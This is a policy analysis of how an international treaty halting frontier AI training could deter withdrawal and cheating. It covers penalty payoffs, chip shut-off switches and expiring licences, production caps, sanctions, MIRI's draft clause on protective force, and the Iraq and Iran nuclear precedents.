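| 0 | 50% | 30 | 5 | Leaves openly |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 5 | Leaves openly |
| 40 | 50% | −10 | 5 | Trains in secret |
| 40 | 60% | −10 | −4 | Stays and complies |

Raising the exit cost from 20 to 40 makes matters worse if the chance of detection stays at 50%. It keeps the state in the treaty and complying only if inspectors also become good enough to make cheating not worthwhile. A heavier penalty for cheating would work as well as better inspection. If the penalty for being caught were 60 instead of 40, secret training would have a value of −5 even with a 50% chance of detection.

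The treaty should therefore always punish a secret breach more severely than an open withdrawal. For example, a state that withdrew openly might lose its chip supply, while a state caught cheating would also lose its trade privileges and the model it had trained. MIRI's terms come close to doing the opposite. A state that withdrew openly would have to give up all its large chip clusters, while a state caught cheating would face penalties chosen by the Executive Council by consensus, and the United States or China could veto any penalty against itself.

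## Could chips and data centres be arranged so that leaving gains nothing?

Treaty penalties work only if other governments carry them out, and the United States or China could resist most of them. A physical arrangement might instead remove the reason for leaving, because a government that leaves a halt to train a model gains little if its chips stop working when it goes. Finke describes a favourable scenario in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them.

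### What makes a good hostage

Economists have studied such arrangements as an exchange of hostages. Rulers who distrusted each other once sent relatives to live in each other's households, so a ruler who broke the peace endangered his own family. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling treated hostages as a way to make promises believable where no court can enforce them. He saw the nuclear balance as a modern exchange of hostages, with each side's population exposed to the other's missiles.

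Oliver Williamson, another economist, applied the idea to business contracts in *Credible Commitments* (1983). He considered the danger that the holder will want to keep the hostage. The safest hostage is therefore one that is worth a great deal to the giver and nothing to the holder. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the uglier one, because the captor will be less tempted to keep her.

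AI chips fail this test because anyone can use them. A switch that only disables chips does better, because its holder can use it to hurt the chips' owner but not to train AI.

A shut-off also differs from a fine because it can reduce the gain from racing. In the earlier example, an exit cost of 80 was needed to keep a government in the halt when its gain from racing was 100 and its expected loss was 20. If a shut-off disabled four-fifths of its chips, the gain and the expected loss might both fall by four-fifths, to 20 and 4. An exit cost of 16 would then be enough.

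### Four arrangements

No arrangement of this kind is standard in published proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for AI agreements. Four included shut-off switches, three included licences that a chip can check offline, and two included caps on chip production.

Shut-off switches would let another party disable a state's chips remotely. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows for equipment that lets the Executive Council do this if it cannot verify compliance. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States and China, the two states that matter most, could each block the disabling of their own chips. As drafted, the switch would work against a state without that veto, such as Brazil.

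Chips could be built to stop working unless other states keep renewing their licences. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) outlines one design, which adds a processor to each AI chip to check and enforce agreed rules. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small locks across the chip itself.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* how several governments could share control of AI chips. The chips would accept new rules only if every approving state had signed them, and each set of rules would expire after, say, three months. If nobody renewed the rules, the chips would lock. No state could then abandon the agreement suddenly. A state that makes its own chips could still leave gradually by producing some without locks,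 but the others would have time to react.

**Clusters in third countries.** Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour gathering AI chips in fewer countries to make verification easier, because fewer governments would then have to cooperate. Companies could still own the chips and use them from abroad. This arrangement could also discourage states from leaving the halt. If the United States and China each moved most of their training clusters to Brazil and one of them then left, Brazil could cut the power to that country's clusters the same day.

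**Production caps.** A cap limits how many chips a state has when it leaves, though it takes nothing from the state at that point. Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth.

| Arrangement | What a departing state loses | How soon | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut-off switches | Every chip that has one | Almost at once | Needs research; no working prototype |
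| Expiring licences from several states | Every chip that needs one | When the last licence runs out | No prototype of shared control |
| Clusters in third countries | Every chip at the site | The same day | Ordinary data centres would do |
| Production caps | The stockpile it would have built | Over several years | Monitoring is feasible now |

### How far off the hardware is

The readiness ratings for the two kinds of lock come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assessed 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware. Inspections and export controls are usable today, but the locks that a treaty would most need are among the least mature.

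Ansari cites an estimate that secure chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had started in December 2026, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Adding locks to existing chips could be faster. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to design a secure processor and a tamper-proof case, and about another year to make and fit them. AI tools may shorten the design work, though engineers would still need physical access to millions of chips.

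Older chips would remain a problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that much of the world's computing power would stay outside any hardware regime during a long transition. If total computing power doubled every six months, today's chips would make up only about 6% of it after two years. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share. A stock large enough to train a dangerous model today will still be large enough in two years.

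Inspectors can already watch a data centre and confirm that it is switched off, but a government that leaves the treaty can send them home and turn the power back on. Until reliable locks exist, other states would have something to take from that government only if it had clusters abroad.

States would also have to trust the locks on chips. The security features in today's chips mainly protect cloud customers and were not designed for a chip owned by a hostile government. Ansari argues that a lock need not be unbreakable if inspectors can find evidence of tampering, which is roughly how nuclear safeguards work.

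Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs guard against hidden flaws by building overlapping parts of each lock, so that neither has to trust the other's work. Testers could also sample chips at random. If someone had altered 1,000 chips, testing one chip in every thousand would have a 63% chance of catching at least one altered chip.

### Whoever holds the switch can abuse it

Brazil could cut the power to the American cluster when the treaty required it, but it could also seize the chips. A stronger state might threaten Brazil into keeping the power on. A host that both great powers trusted not to steal their chips would probably be too weak to resist pressure from either. Locks that also required the owner's approval would make stolen chips useless to the host, but they would again require hardware that does not exist.

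Licences remove the temptation to steal, but a state could still use them to coerce another. China could refuse to renew American licences until the United States lifted its export controls, even if the United States had kept every promise. The pressure would be severe if the licensed chips also ran existing models for hospitals and banks. Ansari notes that the IAEA has no power to disable a country's nuclear plants remotely, and governments would be wary of giving anyone a similar power over AI.

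A licence that any one government could renew would prevent this blackmail, but a departing state could then renew its own. If two governments must both approve, either can refuse renewal to punish an exit, but it can also threaten to refuse as blackmail. The ability to retaliate gives each some protection, since the United States could answer a Chinese refusal by withholding its own signature from Chinese chips. With three approving states and a majority rule, no single state could block a renewal, but Aarne and Petrie warn that two could combine to make demands of the third.

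They also suggest a guaranteed minimum, under which small clusters and approved models would always run. A lapse would then stop training without affecting the hospitals. This is close to what a halt needs, but they think it would be very hard to build into early versions. Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler option, which is to limit the connections between groups of chips so that they can run models but cannot train large ones efficiently. This needs only minor changes to existing technology, but it depends on continued monitoring, so it would not restrain a state that had expelled the inspectors.

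Accidents are a further risk. Suppose, for illustration, that two governments must both sign every renewal, and each has a 1% chance of missing one through a technical fault or an official's mistake. If those chances are independent, about 2% of renewals would fail by accident.

| Length of licence | Longest a departing state can keep computing | Chance of an accidental lapse within a year |
|---|---|---|
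| One week | One week | 65% |
| One month | One month | 21% |
| Three months | Three months | 8% |
| One year | One year | 2% |

A grace period of a few days and a backup channel would prevent most of these lapses. On these figures, three months between renewals looks like a reasonable compromise, although a state that knew in advance it would leave could do so the day after a renewal and do a good deal of training before the next one was due.

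### When the lock holds only one side

A lock that stops a state from leaving also stops its rival from responding. If one government secretly freed its own chips, the other would still be unable to train. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare this with an agreement based on verification, in which the processors added to the chips provide proof of how each state uses them but block nothing. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it is worth nothing. A race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, which is also worth nothing. A state that breaks the agreement first can therefore expect:

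1.5 × 0.9 × its chance of winning

A state gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning is above 74%. If the processors only verify compliance, the rival can restart as soon as it detects the breach, so the chance stays near 50% and the expected value of breaking the agreement is about 0.68. If locks held the rival back and raised the chance to, say, 90%, the expected value would be 1.22.

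They conclude that the agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, provided that it dealt with the dangers for as long as the verification worked. But the result is sensitive to the payoffs. If winning were worth 2, a 56% chance of winning would be enough to tempt a state to leave, and verification without locks would have very little margin.

For an AI halt, the choice depends on whether negotiators are more afraid of open withdrawal or secret cheating. Locks are better against a government that announces its exit, because its chips soon stop working. If a government might cheat in secret, verification without locks is better because its rivals can still respond. A treaty could combine the two by letting a neutral panel unlock an injured state's chips without the cheater's signature, but both great powers would then have to trust the panel with that key.

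### Unequal dependence

China has far less computing power to put at risk. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. That compares only two sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI ownership figures that put China's share of the world's frontier AI chips at 5.5% (1.12 million of 20.2 million), though China may also own some of the chips whose owners are unknown.

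If each country could shut off all the other's chips, the United States would be putting many times more capacity at risk than China, and an American president would have trouble defending that to the Senate. For the halt, however, the capacity each state would have left matters more than the capacity it would lose. If the locks left both countries with the same small number of working chips, neither could race far.

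China could also escape a lock that covered only American designs, because Huawei makes its own AI chips and China could keep using them after leaving the halt. There are too few of them to match the American stock today, so the lock would still slow China considerably. A lasting arrangement would have to cover Huawei's chips too, perhaps with each side building the cases that protect the other's chips.

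Aarne and Petrie suggest deliberately spreading out the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make AI chips alone. No country now has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips. China is spending heavily to build one, and Ansari reports that experts disagree about how far behind it is. With each year of progress, a foreign lock would restrain China less and a production cap would be harder to police.

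### Keeping the stock small

A cap would limit the growth in computing power that shortens the response window in Gan's model. If the stock of chips stayed roughly level, a state that left in the third year of a halt would have little more computing power for training than one that left in the first.

Scher and colleagues worry about a state that joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws. Their draft therefore controls chipmaking machines more strictly than chips, which last only a few years. Members may normally buy chips from one another, but the Council must approve each transfer of machines, taking into account the risk that the buyer will leave.

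The cap limits what factories produce but not what they could produce. A state could comply by running its factories at half speed, then leave and double its output without building anything. Negotiators would also need to limit the number of production lines, or keep essential machinery in different countries.

A more drastic option is to destroy the existing chips and close the factories. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. They reject this option because the world would lose the benefits of today's AI and because they think monitoring can work. Governments would more readily accept keeping and monitoring the chips, but a state that left would then start with a large stock of them.

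### What a lock on chips cannot hold

All four arrangements restrain a state less if it can make progress with fewer chips. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the company's models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

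Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres of about 10,000 advanced chips but may miss smaller ones. They expect controls on known sites and new chips to keep working as the number of chips needed falls, while the search for hidden chips fails first. A departing state could then lose nearly all its declared chips and still have enough in an undeclared building for the training run.

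Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a shut-off would slow that work as well as the final training run. Algorithms already discovered would still be available, though, and inspectors would find ideas much harder to account for than chips. Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

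A state cannot hand over its knowledge as a hostage, because it can keep a copy of any model weights it gives to another country, and its engineers will remember how they trained the model. Aarne and Petrie describe a partial exception, in which secure chips prevent a model's weights from moving to unapproved hardware. If the licence lapsed, a departing state would lose the use of the model as well as the chips. This works only if developers train the model inside the secure system from the start, so it would not help with a triggering model whose weights were already on ordinary servers.

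### Installing the locks before anyone needs them

All these arrangements would have to be in place before activation. A government that has just learned that a powerful model is possible will not send its chips to Brazil or wait several years for engineers to fit locks. But governments have little reason to accept the arrangements before activation, because a foreign veto over their data centres would be a burden from the first day, when the rest of the treaty would still require little of them.

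Aarne and Petrie accept that governments are unlikely to adopt anything like their system unless they are convinced that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. The finding that activates the halt might convince them, but the hardware would still be years away at that point.

States could begin with steps that cost less and have other uses. They could register their chips, which would also help them catch smugglers. Ansari cites an estimate that a network for checking the location of chips by software would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Governments could also jointly fund lock designs and require manufacturers to include them in new chips. Scher and Thiergart list secure hardware, chip tracking and protection of model weights among the work that must start early.

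Governments might then prefer to leave the locks inactive until the trigger is met. That would avoid years of possible blackmail and accidental lapses, but a state that wanted to leave could refuse to activate its own locks. Long licences would not solve the problem either, because a chip with a five-year licence could run for up to five years after its owner left. The locks would work from the first day of the halt only if states had already been renewing each other's licences every few months, perhaps for years, before the treaty stopped any training.

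## Would the other parties punish a state that left, or follow it out?

A government considering leaving a halt will ask how likely the others are to impose the treaty's penalties. In the earlier example, an exit cost of 80 was enough to keep a government in the halt. If that government thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the others will impose the penalty, the penalty has to be 320 to have the same effect.

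### Why the others might do nothing

Sanctions cost the states that impose them, so each state would rather leave the job to the others. Suppose ten states remain in a halt after one has left. Imposing sanctions costs a state 5, and each state's sanctions are worth 2 to each of the ten, because they slow down the state that left. If all ten take part, each gains 20 and pays 5, for a net gain of 15. But a state that lets the other nine do it gains 18 and pays nothing. If every government reasons this way, none of them imposes sanctions.

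A powerful state that leaves can also retaliate against those that punish it. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. China responded with high tariffs of its own and restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets. By mid-May the two governments had agreed to a truce.

Governments sometimes punish a great power at their own expense. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia could veto sanctions in the Security Council, so they acted without the Council. But China and India kept trading with Russia, and the war continued.

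Those governments did not want to do what Russia had done. In an AI halt, the state best able to punish an exit would usually be the other great power. It would have idle data centres of its own and might welcome the exit as a reason to restart them.

### The choice after a great power leaves

Suppose China leaves a halt and resumes training. The United States could stay in the halt and punish China, renegotiate, or resume training itself. In Gan's model, a government that finds out in time that its rival has restarted will restart too, because it values a race at 1.0 and waiting at 0.6.

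Those payoffs can also show when it makes sense to try sanctions first. A mutual pause is worth 2.5. Suppose sanctions lower the United States' payoff by 0.2, an invented figure.

| What the United States does | Payoff if China returns | Payoff if it does not | Chance of return that makes this better than restarting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposes sanctions and keeps waiting | 2.3 | 0.4 | 32% |
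| Imposes sanctions, then restarts in time if they fail | 2.3 | 0.8 | 13% |

Trying sanctions first looks attractive, even if they will probably fail, as long as the United States can still restart in time. In the baseline, it has 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 by month 24, and it would need part of that time to get its programme running. Sanctions rarely change a government's mind that quickly. If the United States left instead, China would have even less reason to wait, because it would fall further behind every month.

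The two sides could still renegotiate after both have restarted AI development, because both still prefer a mutual pause to a race. The leaver would probably ask for better terms in return for coming back. To avoid rewarding the exit, the others could offer only changes that apply to everyone, such as more inspections of suspicious sites.

Few of the other parties have enough chips to join a race. For them, following a great power out would mostly mean choosing a side, perhaps by hosting its data centres or selling it equipment. The risk of a chain of withdrawals therefore comes mainly from the second great power, which would keep pausing alone only if it feared a catastrophe far more than it wanted to win the race.

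### MIRI's Article XII

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues tries to give the remaining parties an alternative to racing. Its Article XII allows "Protective Actions", which include force, against anyone who tries to build ASI. It works like this:

1. A party has credible evidence that a state or other actor is breaking the agreement's limits in order to build or deploy ASI, or is about to.
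2. Except in an emergency, governments first try trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
3. If those fail, a party may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or disable or bomb the facilities. The action must be necessary and proportionate.
4. The attacker publishes its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government.
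5. It stops when the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, when the chips have been verifiably surrendered or destroyed, or when it decides for itself that the threat is over.

These rules apply to parties and non-parties alike, including a state that has withdrawn. Treaties usually leave such threats implicit, but the paper spells this one out on the grounds that deterrence depends on it and that written limits may prevent abuse.

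A party can act without the Executive Council's approval, so the United States and China could not use their Council vetoes to stop an attack. The Council reviews the action only afterwards. Because it decides by consensus, either country could probably block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

Under the article, parties also promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action. That promise no longer binds a state that has left the treaty, which is the case where it matters most. Even a state that was still a party would probably respond if a foreign government bombed its data centres.

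The legal basis is shaky too. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Some governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, but a training run is much less obviously an imminent attack. Parties could arguably consent to such measures in advance, but that consent would not cover a state that never joined.

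### Sabotage as a deterrent

This kind of threat may not require a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state does not try to build superintelligence because it expects its rivals to wreck the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors say this situation may soon exist between the major powers, and deny that they are calling for attacks.

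The attraction for a halt is that a successful cyberattack could stop the leaver while everyone else kept pausing.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may be the default, with sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and model poisoning to destroying data centres or chip factories. The regime would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could damage it, which would be harder once a departing state had expelled the inspectors.

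*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises a second objection. It argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on threatening missile strikes, and that this would be dangerously unstable. A government whose only options are bombing a nuclear power and doing nothing may well do nothing, and its rival will know this.

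The nuclear comparison is also imperfect. A country retaliating for a nuclear attack knows the attack has happened, but a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, on evidence that may be wrong. Waiting for better evidence risks acting too late, so each side has a reason to strike early.

Covert sabotage has a mixed record. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021.

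### Iraq: bombs and inspectors

Iraq secretly worked on a nuclear weapon in the 1980s while it was a party to the NPT. Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a more determined secret programme.

Inspectors later did more than bombing to end Iraq's nuclear program. When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, American planners had listed two nuclear targets, according to the US Air Force's survey of the air war. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty nuclear sites. They could search the country because Iraq had lost the war and the Security Council had made disarmament a condition of lifting a near-total trade embargo.

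Iraq obstructed the UN inspectors for years and stopped cooperating with them in 1998. The United States and Britain responded that December with Operation Desert Fox, four days of bombing. The inspectors left just before it started and did not return for almost four years. The two governments invaded in 2003 over weapons that American investigators later concluded Iraq no longer had. Desert Fox punished Iraq for shutting out inspectors, but it also helped leave other governments unsure what Iraq was doing.

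### What the strikes on Iran achieved

Before the June 2025 strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants. Afterward, the agencies estimated nine months to a year, a delay of roughly six months, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald from May 2026.

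Two months of renewed war in 2026 did not change the estimate. American forces had concentrated on conventional military targets, and Iran's enriched uranium was probably in tunnels too deep for their bombs to reach. American officials considered sending troops to retrieve it.

Others have given very different figures. An early American assessment put the delay at only a few months, which the White House called "flat-out wrong" (NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025)). Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, estimated three to five years. The estimates may differ partly because some measure the time to build a single bomb and others the time to rebuild a whole programme. Israel also killed leading nuclear scientists, and the former inspector David Albright thinks this made it much less certain that an Iranian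 bomb would work.

The effect on inspections is clearer. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the sequence:

- The agency stopped its checks when the attacks began on 13 June 2025 and had decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.
- On 2 July, Iran suspended cooperation by law.
- On 9 September, the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about its uranium.
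- The agency stopped its checks again when the second round of attacks began on 28 February 2026.

Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared facilities escaped damage in 2025, but in spring 2026 Iran let IAEA inspectors into only the Bushehr power plant. Bushehr was still the only site they visited in the quarter before the IAEA board met in November, when four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

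The strikes were only part of the cause, since Iran had already closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors and withdrawn their wider access rights in February 2021. But the attacks gave it a new argument. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

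Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. A state that expects an attack may see a list of its declared data centres as a list of targets, so a treaty that threatens force could make honest declarations harder to get.

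The attacks also did not seem to make Iran more willing to compromise. American analysts judged in July 2026 that continuing strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position (Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026)). Iran has stayed in the NPT, perhaps partly from fear of attack, but most of its sites are closed to inspectors.

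Bombing might work better against AI than against a nuclear programme in one respect. A large data centre needs a lot of power and cooling, so it is harder to hide in a tunnel than a few hundred kilograms of uranium. If the other parties also controlled the chip supply, the state that left could not easily replace what it lost. But it could keep copies of its models and algorithms elsewhere.

### No precedent with a great power

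Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and no government has bombed a nuclear-armed great power to make it keep an arms agreement. The nearest cases are attacks that governments considered and abandoned. American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and Soviet leaders considered it in 1969, when China had a small arsenal. Ukraine has attacked strategic bombers inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response, but Ukraine was already defending itself against an invasion.

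Article XII is therefore a serious threat to a middle-sized country if the United States and China both support an attack, but a doubtful one if either is the target. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to accept limited military action once they understand the danger of ASI. They may be right, since a government too frightened of ASI to restart its own training, and so unable to threaten a race, might be the most willing to risk sabotage. But the threat would work only if the departing state believed this, and it may have left because it thought the danger was exaggerated.

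### Keeping the rest in

If force against a great power is unlikely, the remaining parties need other reasons to stay. How long they could safely stay depends on who left. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next country caught up. Members would therefore have time to respond if a country such as France left, but very little if China did.

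The remaining coalition would have to be large enough to control the chip supply. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could probably do this together if China left, but the other four would struggle to do it if the United States left.

States may also hesitate to punish a state that leaves because they fear being the only one to do so. The Paris Agreement dealt with a similar fear about joining by taking effect only once at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of emissions, had ratified it. A halt treaty could require each party to impose sanctions only once enough chip-producing states had confirmed that they would do the same. To avoid months of delay, parties would need to pass the necessary laws before anyone left.

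States would be less tempted to leave enforcement to others if they benefited from imposing the penalties. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their own terms make it worthwhile to join and comply. If the treaty capped chip production, the states that joined the sanctions could receive the leaver's share of chips to run permitted models. In the example with ten states, a share worth 4 would raise the gain from taking part from 15 to 19, above the 18 from standing aside. The scheme would do less to stop a great power from following the leaver out, because extra chips would not give it the permission to train that it wants.

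Rules for a partial halt could prevent one exit from ending all restraint. The treaty might let the remaining parties train models as large as the leaver's but no larger, under inspection, and require them to stop again when the leaver stops. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. If a leaver trained a model with 10^25, the limit for everyone else would rise to 10^25 instead of disappearing. The remaining parties would have to estimate the size of that run from outside. If the leaver kept training larger models, they would still be in a race, though it would be slower and better inspected.

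The parties could agree to a fixed waiting period, such as 60 days after an exit, in which they would impose sanctions and negotiate before anyone resumed training. In Gan's baseline, 60 days would use up a sixth of the response window at the start of a halt but more than a third by month 24, so the waiting period should shorten as the halt goes on.

A state that leaves also needs a quick way back in, or it has no reason to stop once the penalties have begun. The treaty should set out the steps for returning, because governments in a crisis will argue about their order. In June 2026, for example, the head of the IAEA said inspectors would visit Iran's enrichment sites as part of an interim deal with the United States, while Iran said they could come only after a final deal (Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026)), and five months later the inspectors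 were still waiting to visit.

A halt treaty could require a returning state to stop training on the first day and admit inspectors within a week. Sanctions would end in stages as the inspectors confirmed its compliance. The state would also have to surrender any model it had trained while outside the treaty, though inspectors could never be certain that it had deleted every copy.
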